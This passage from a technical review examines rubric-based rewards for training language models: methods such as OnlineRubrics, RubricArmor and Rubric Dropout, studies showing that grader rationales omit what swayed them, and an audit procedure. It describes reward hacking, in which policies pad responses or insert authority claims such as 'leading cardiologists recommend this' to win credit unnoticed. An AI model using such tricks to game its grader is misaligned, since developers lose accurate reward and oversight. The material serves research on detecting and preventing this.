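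Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a proof. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits. The error in the training update, measured as the distance between the update's direction under the true reward and under the rubric, is then at most:

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] × Σ |wₘ|

The first factor depends on how sensitive the policy π is to changes in its parameters. The sum covers the weights wₘ of the missing criteria, so adding a true missing criterion lowers the limit. The proof does not apply if o3-mini invents a bad criterion. It also does not apply if quality isn't a sum of separate parts, and Sadler argues that it isn't for open-ended work.

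The researchers tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts. The win rates below, in percent, come from AlpacaEval, which also has a version that corrects for length, and from Arena-Hard:

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
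| With criteria from single responses added | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after the correction for length. This fits the finding that rubrics encourage longer responses. OnlineRubrics raised the corrected rate by 2.4 to 3.5 points over human-written rubrics alone, so it seems to improve more than length, though by much less than the ordinary win rates suggest. It also did better than criteria that o3-mini wrote from single responses, which suggests that comparing responses helped. However, the study did not measure how often the policy exploited the rubric, so it doesn't directly show that OnlineRubrics reduced reward hacking.

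Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also change rubrics during training in *DR Tulu*, which trains a model to write research reports. This approach suits long reports because a rubric's author is unlikely to foresee all the many faults they could have. Wang and colleagues cite *DR Tulu*'s use of negative constraints, which penalise unwanted behaviour, as another way to reduce reward hacking.

### Strengthening the rubric before training

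A rubric can separate bad responses from good ones but still fail to separate good from excellent. This matters more as the policy improves and its responses earn similar scores. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using the best available responses to refine the criteria. If two excellent responses both recommend the right dose of bicarbonate, a new criterion might give credit for explaining when to test the patient's blood again.

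Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look instead for bad responses that a rubric would accept. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker, itself a language model, writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A grader checks that the response earns full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the response loses points.
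4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria detect the defect and that the revision hasn't damaged the others.

The system stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check. The method also tightens vague criteria that would let a wrong explanation pass, which addresses some of the loose wording that leads to grader errors.

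Yang and colleagues measured how often each kind of rubric favoured the better response on nine sets of response pairs. Rubrics written directly from the prompt averaged 70.1%, those from *Chasing the Tail* 74.0%, and those from RubricArmor 77.1%. On one collection, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement did not come from much longer lists. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the defective response, the average fell to 71.7%.

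The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Chasing the Tail* had a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate, 40.0% to 39.6%, but RubricArmor led 33.6% to 31.9% after the correction for length. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since longer responses are a common way to exploit a rubric.

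A policy tries many thousands of responses during training, so it may find a weakness that an attacker missed after trying only a few. Repairing the rubric also depends on the judge that confirms the defect. If that judge mistakes an unusual but good response for a bad one, the revised rubric will penalise the policy for writing something similar.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) grade responses at each training step on a random subset of a fixed rubric. They usually drop 30% or 50% of the criteria and always keep at least three. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit only on steps that include that criterion. Dropping criteria requires no extra calls to the grader.

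Before GRPO rescales the scores, the method does not change which responses training favours on average, but it makes some advantages noisier than others. Suppose one response is 6 points above its group's average because of a single criterion, while another is 1 point above on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the first and about 1.2 for the second. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they offer this only as an intuition.

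They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the responses on different test questions every 20 steps. These are Claude's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters, in percent. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600:

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
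|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy still lost 16.4 points after its peak when dropout removed half of the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout were similar in medicine, while in science the peak was slightly higher with dropout. A developer who could recognise the peak would therefore do better to stop there without dropout than to train to step 600 with it. Dropout helps most when the developer cannot afford a stronger grader to find the peak. The study had only one run per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

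Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If dropout independently removes each of the bicarbonate rubric's two overlapping criteria half the time, both disappear on only a quarter of the steps. So Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It improved the late scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

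Dropout makes any single grader error a less reliable source of reward. It can't add a criterion the rubric is missing, because it only removes criteria, and it can remove the one that matters most. In the earlier ibuprofen example, when a training step omits the penalty for the careless dose, the response that recommends that dose earns 10 points and the safer one earns 8, so training reinforces the dangerous advice more strongly. Later steps that include the penalty should correct this on average, but a developer could reasonably exempt serious safety criteria from dropout.

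## Do a grader's written reasons show why it gave its verdict?

A grader's written reasons, or rationale, don't reliably show why it gave its verdict. A rationale can describe the response accurately and support the verdict but leave out what decided it. In two studies, graders often chose a different text when researchers swapped the texts' labels, such as their dates, yet most of the graders rarely or never mentioned the labels in their rationales. Rationales still help an auditor because they point to passages that anyone can check. To learn what caused a verdict, the auditor has to change something the grader sees and have it judge again.

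### Accuracy, support and cause

In the ibuprofen example, 5 points depend on the criterion "Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect". Suppose the grader marks it as met and writes, "The response warns that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective." An auditor can check this sentence for three properties:

| Property | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the response contain this warning? | Read the response |
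| Support | Would such a warning meet the criterion? | Read the criterion |
| Cause | Did the warning lead the grader to its verdict? | Change the response and grade it again |

A rationale can have some of these properties without the others. If the response contains no such warning, the sentence about the warning is inaccurate, though it would support the verdict if true. "The response recommends drinking water" might be accurate but wouldn't support the verdict. If the grader would have accepted any response that claims to follow cardiologists' advice, the sentence about the warning could be accurate and support the verdict without naming what caused it.

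A grader could also give a poor justification that names the actual cause of its verdict, such as "I accepted this because it claims to come from cardiologists." An auditor would learn more from that than from a more convincing explanation that didn't mention the cardiologists.

The cause of the grader's verdict matters most in training. If a claim about cardiologists earns the points, the policy can learn to keep the claim and drop the warning.

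### Swapping the labels on fixed texts

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from the website Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They gave the texts invented labels, for example dating the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. Then they swapped the labels and left everything else the same, including the order of the texts. The table shows how often each grader chose the first text:

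| Grader and texts | First text has the 2025 label | First text has the 1950 label | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 |

The researchers used settings that make a grader's output repeatable, so a 30-point shift means that at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 choices depended on the labels, and more if some choices shifted in the opposite direction.

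Source labels also affected the models' choices. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the researchers swapped the labels. For stories, swapping "human" and "language model" labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 22, in favour of the human label. The smallest shifts in the study, of 3 or 4 points, could be due to chance.

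The graders never mentioned a label in the roughly 3,400 rationales they wrote across all these combinations. They gave reasons such as clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

A date or an author's expertise is sometimes relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 would leave out the structure of DNA, so a sensible reader might trust it less. But a grader that took the date into account should have mentioned it. The graders were told to give a brief reason and, for the explanations, to consider correctness and clarity, which may partly explain the omission. Even so, an auditor who read only the rationales would have found no sign that the labels mattered.

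Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in both studies, so the second is better read as an extension than as an independent replication. The table shows the results for stories. Shifts are in percentage points towards the newer date or the educated author, and "mentions" is the share of rationales that refer to the label:

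| Grader | Date: shift | Date: mentions | Education: shift | Education: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The study's title overstates its findings, because two of the six graders often mentioned the date labels when they compared explanations. Gemma mentioned them in 46% of those rationales and Qwen in 57%, while the other four never did. Gemma and Qwen still favoured the newer label, by 37 and 32 points respectively.

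Mentioning a label in a rationale doesn't prove that the label affected the choice, either. Qwen referred to the authors' ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for explanations and Gemma in 25%, yet swapping those labels shifted their choices by 3 and 0 points, respectively. Some choices may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, but neither grader showed a consistent preference. A developer who searched the rationales for signs of bias would have flagged these ethnicity labels and missed the dates that strongly affected Claude 3 Haiku's choices.

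All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current graders may behave differently. The graders also compared whole texts without a rubric. A date label probably influences a grader less when it checks whether a response recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate than when it chooses the better of two stories. Consistent with this, Marioriyad and colleagues report larger average shifts and fewer mentions for stories than for explanations.

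Developers don't normally attach such labels to responses during training, but a policy can write its own. It might begin a response with "According to the latest 2026 guidelines" or claim that an expert has checked the advice. If this sways the grader, the policy can learn to write it every time, and the developer may see no sign of this in the rationales.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

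A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. A grader's written reasons can therefore influence its verdict only if it writes them before the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues, who compared yes-or-no verdicts with ratings, also compared three formats for the grader's output: reasons then a verdict, a verdict then reasons, and a verdict alone. They used the same two small policies, two graders and four test sets, again making 16 settings. Putting the verdict before the reasons led to the highest average score in 12 of them, including two ties.

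The advantage depended on the grader. With the weak grader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the format was best or tied for best in all eight settings. In one of the clearest cases, the smaller policy scored 0.414 on ResearchQA with this format and 0.371 when the reasons came first. With GPT-OSS-20B, the format was best or tied for best in only four of the eight settings, and most differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

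Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write mistaken reasons and then give a verdict that follows from them. Giving the verdict first would prevent this. But this doesn't explain why results differ between a verdict followed by reasons and a verdict alone, since in both formats the grader hasn't written any reasons when it gives its verdict. When GPT-OSS-20B graded Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses, all eight responses tied in 38.8% of groups with verdicts alone and in only 8.4% when reasons followed.

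The reasons can't have caused this gap. One possible cause is the instructions, which asked for an explanation in one format and forbade it in the other. The two policies also learned to write different responses during training. Either way, the format of a request for reasons can affect the results even when the reasons have no way to do so.

The study also measured whether the reasons supported the verdict. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged this from the response, the criterion, the verdict and the reasons. Under its instructions, reasons for "met" had to cover every part of the criterion, while reasons for "not met" had to identify at least one missing or insufficient part. Reasons too vague to justify the verdict counted as inconsistent.

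By this measure, reasons written after the verdict were more consistent with it than reasons written before it in seven of eight settings, even though the later reasons couldn't have produced the verdict. This makes sense, because a grader that has already answered "met" only has to write reasons that justify that answer. So consistency shows that the reasons support the verdict, but it isn't evidence that they led to it.

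Reasons written after a verdict can still name its actual cause. If a warning about ibuprofen led the grader to mark a criterion as met, it may also lead the grader to mention the warning in its explanation. Some models also write out their reasoning in a separate text before they answer, and a later explanation may summarise it correctly.

A grader that writes its reasons before its verdict might still have given the same verdict whatever it wrote. A developer can test this by cutting the reasons short, or changing a sentence in them, and asking for the verdict again. If the verdict never changes, the written reasons probably didn't determine it.

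### Reasoning through criteria

A more structured explanation might seem more trustworthy. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three formats, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as graders:

- **Plain verdict:** the grader says which of two summaries is better, or calls a tie, and explains its choice briefly.
- **Set criteria:** the grader does the same but first receives instructions to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
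- **Evidence first:** the grader writes notes on each of the four criteria, with quotations or references to specific passages. It then scores the summaries using only those notes and gives its verdict.

In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been clearly better. The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five graders:

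| Measure | Plain verdict | Set criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that fit the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Explanations that fit the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The last two rows count explanations whose language matched the change, such as those that praise padding as "detail" or a confident tone as "precision". These explanations can sound like judgements of content even though the content is the same.

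Giving the graders set criteria made them more easily swayed by padding, even though conciseness was one of the four criteria. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency led graders to reward a confident tone too much. Padding could have a similar effect by making a summary look more complete.

This isn't strong evidence against rubrics in general. The four criteria name broad qualities, and a criterion like fluency draws attention to style in a way that a specific one like "recommends about 150 mEq" doesn't. It is also unclear how much the graders reasoned through the criteria. The study describes a separate score for each criterion, but the printed prompt calls for only a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation. The ranges for the plain verdict and the set criteria also overlap, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

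The evidence-first format was steadier partly because it produced so many ties. Before the researchers added any labels or padding, graders using it called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, compared with 71% to 84% with set criteria and none with the plain verdict. Most of these ties were probably right, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a grader used in training also has to notice real differences, and nearly equal summaries can't test that.

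Tapwal and colleagues also tested labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive method, but the results are hard to interpret. With the plain verdict and no labels, Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 pairs. It chose it all 1,000 times when the label attributed it to a language model, and still chose it 800 times when the researchers reversed the labels. If Gemma had simply favoured the language-model label, reversing the labels should have brought the number below 540.

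The study covers only small graders and only summaries, so a larger grader with a specific rubric might respond differently. The evidence-first format also doesn't guarantee that the quotations determine the scores. The grader is instructed to rely on its notes, but the printed prompt still includes both summaries.

A developer could enforce the rule by sending the quotations to a second grader that never sees the rest of the response. The quotations would then be the only part of the response that could affect the verdict, but the developer still wouldn't know why the first grader chose them. Yu and colleagues' system does something similar for criteria that a program can check.

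### What rationales are good for

Quotations are the easiest part of a rationale to check. If the grader marks the ibuprofen criterion as met and quotes "ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective", a text search quickly shows whether the response contains those words, which catches invented evidence. A person still has to decide whether the passage meets the criterion, but that takes less time than searching a long response for the passage.

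Quotations help less when the verdict is "not met". If a criterion requires a warning and the grader finds none, it has no passage to quote. Checking that verdict means reading the whole response, or having another grader look for a warning the first one missed.

Researchers can also use rationales to find patterns in more verdicts than people could read. Mahmoud and colleagues used them to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by type of grader error. For each one, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training grader's explanation for accepting it and the three panel models' explanations for rejecting it. GPT-5.4 then described the structure of the mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to a category.

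GPT-5.4 didn't receive the responses, so the categories depend on what the graders wrote about them. Suppose the training grader marked the ibuprofen criterion as met because the response sounded confident, but wrote that the response implied the interaction. The analysis would probably count this as implied content. The panel's explanations could show that the credit was undeserved, but not what had persuaded the training grader.

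Still, the categories suggest repairs that a developer can test. For example, the developer can split compound criteria, grade the same responses again, and check whether the grader gives undeserved credit less often. The repair can be worth making even if the explanations got the cause wrong.

### Stronger evidence for an audit

An auditor can combine rationales with evidence that doesn't depend on the grader's own account:

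| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one feature and regrading | Whether that feature affects the verdict | Causes that nobody thought to test |
| Blind relabelling by people | Whether qualified people agree with the verdict | Why the grader gave it |
| A second grader from another developer | Which verdicts deserve a closer look | Errors that both graders make |
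| Logs of rubric and grader versions | Exactly what the grader judged, and how | Whether the verdict was right |

Regrading an edited response is the only one of these methods that directly tests what caused the verdict. Removing something irrelevant, such as a claim about cardiologists, shouldn't change the verdict. Removing the only warning about ibuprofen should change it from "met" to "not met", and if it doesn't, the grader can't have depended on the warning. Verdicts can change at random, so the auditor should grade each version several times. Removing text also shortens the response, so it helps to remove an unrelated sentence as a comparison.

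In blind relabelling, people judge the response against the criterion without seeing the grader's verdict or rationale, which could influence them. The auditor should mix cases with disputed verdicts among ordinary ones, so that people don't know which are disputed. One person's judgement is rarely enough, since even physicians applying the same criteria often disagree.

A second grader is much cheaper and can check every verdict, but graders can agree closely with each other without agreeing closely with people. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each model agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. But the same models fell well short of perfect agreement with medical experts on other responses.

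Graders from different developers can also share a bias. The six graders in *The Judge Who Never Admits* came from five companies, and all six favoured stories with the newer date. Disagreement between two graders is therefore a good reason to investigate, while agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

Logs make the other methods possible. They should record the response, the exact criteria and weights, and the grader's version, settings, full instructions and raw output. A company can update a model without changing its name, so an auditor who regrades a response months later may be testing a different grader. Without a log that includes the exact text of the criteria, no one could tell whether the inverted pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric earned credit during training.

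### Auditing one verdict

Suppose response 3 in the ibuprofen example, which was clear but useless, had also said, "Check your blood pressure more often while you take ibuprofen. Leading cardiologists recommend this." The grader marks the criterion about weakening the drug's effect as met and writes in its rationale that the advice to check blood pressure implies the interaction.

Those 5 points raise the reward from 0.2 to 0.7. If the other three responses stay the same, the advantage rises from −0.63 to about 0.56, so training now reinforces the response instead of discouraging it. An auditor could examine the verdict as follows, with invented results:

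1. The auditor looks up the verdict in the log. The criterion had no rule about hints at the time. The auditor uses the same criterion, grader version and settings for every later test.
2. The auditor compares the rationale with the response. It is accurate, because the response does advise checking blood pressure. Whether it supports the verdict depends on whether a hint is enough, which the criterion leaves open.
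3. The grader judges the unchanged response ten more times and marks the criterion as met nine times, so the verdict wasn't a fluke.
4. The auditor removes the sentence about cardiologists. The grader now marks the criterion as met only twice in ten attempts. If the sentence made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 such comparisons. Removing an unrelated sentence of similar length leaves the count at nine.
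5. The auditor restores that sentence and removes the advice about blood pressure. The grader never marks the criterion as met.
6. Ten pharmacists judge the original response without seeing the grader's verdict or rationale, and another ten judge the version without the cardiologists. Six in each group accept the criterion.
7. A grader from another developer rejects both versions.

The verdict therefore depended on both the hint and the appeal to authority, but only the hint appeared in the rationale. The appeal to authority made no difference to the pharmacists, which suggests it shouldn't affect the verdict. The pharmacists disagreed about the hint, so the second grader's rejection doesn't prove that the original verdict was wrong.

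The audit leads to two repairs. The rubric's author has to decide whether a hint counts and write the decision into the criterion. The developer has to make the grader ignore appeals to authority, perhaps with new instructions or a different grader, and then repeat the tests. The developer should also search the logs for other responses with similar claims, because this audit covers only one verdict.

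If the author decides that a hint is enough, the original verdict was correct. The grader would still need fixing, because it usually rejects the same hint when the response doesn't mention cardiologists.
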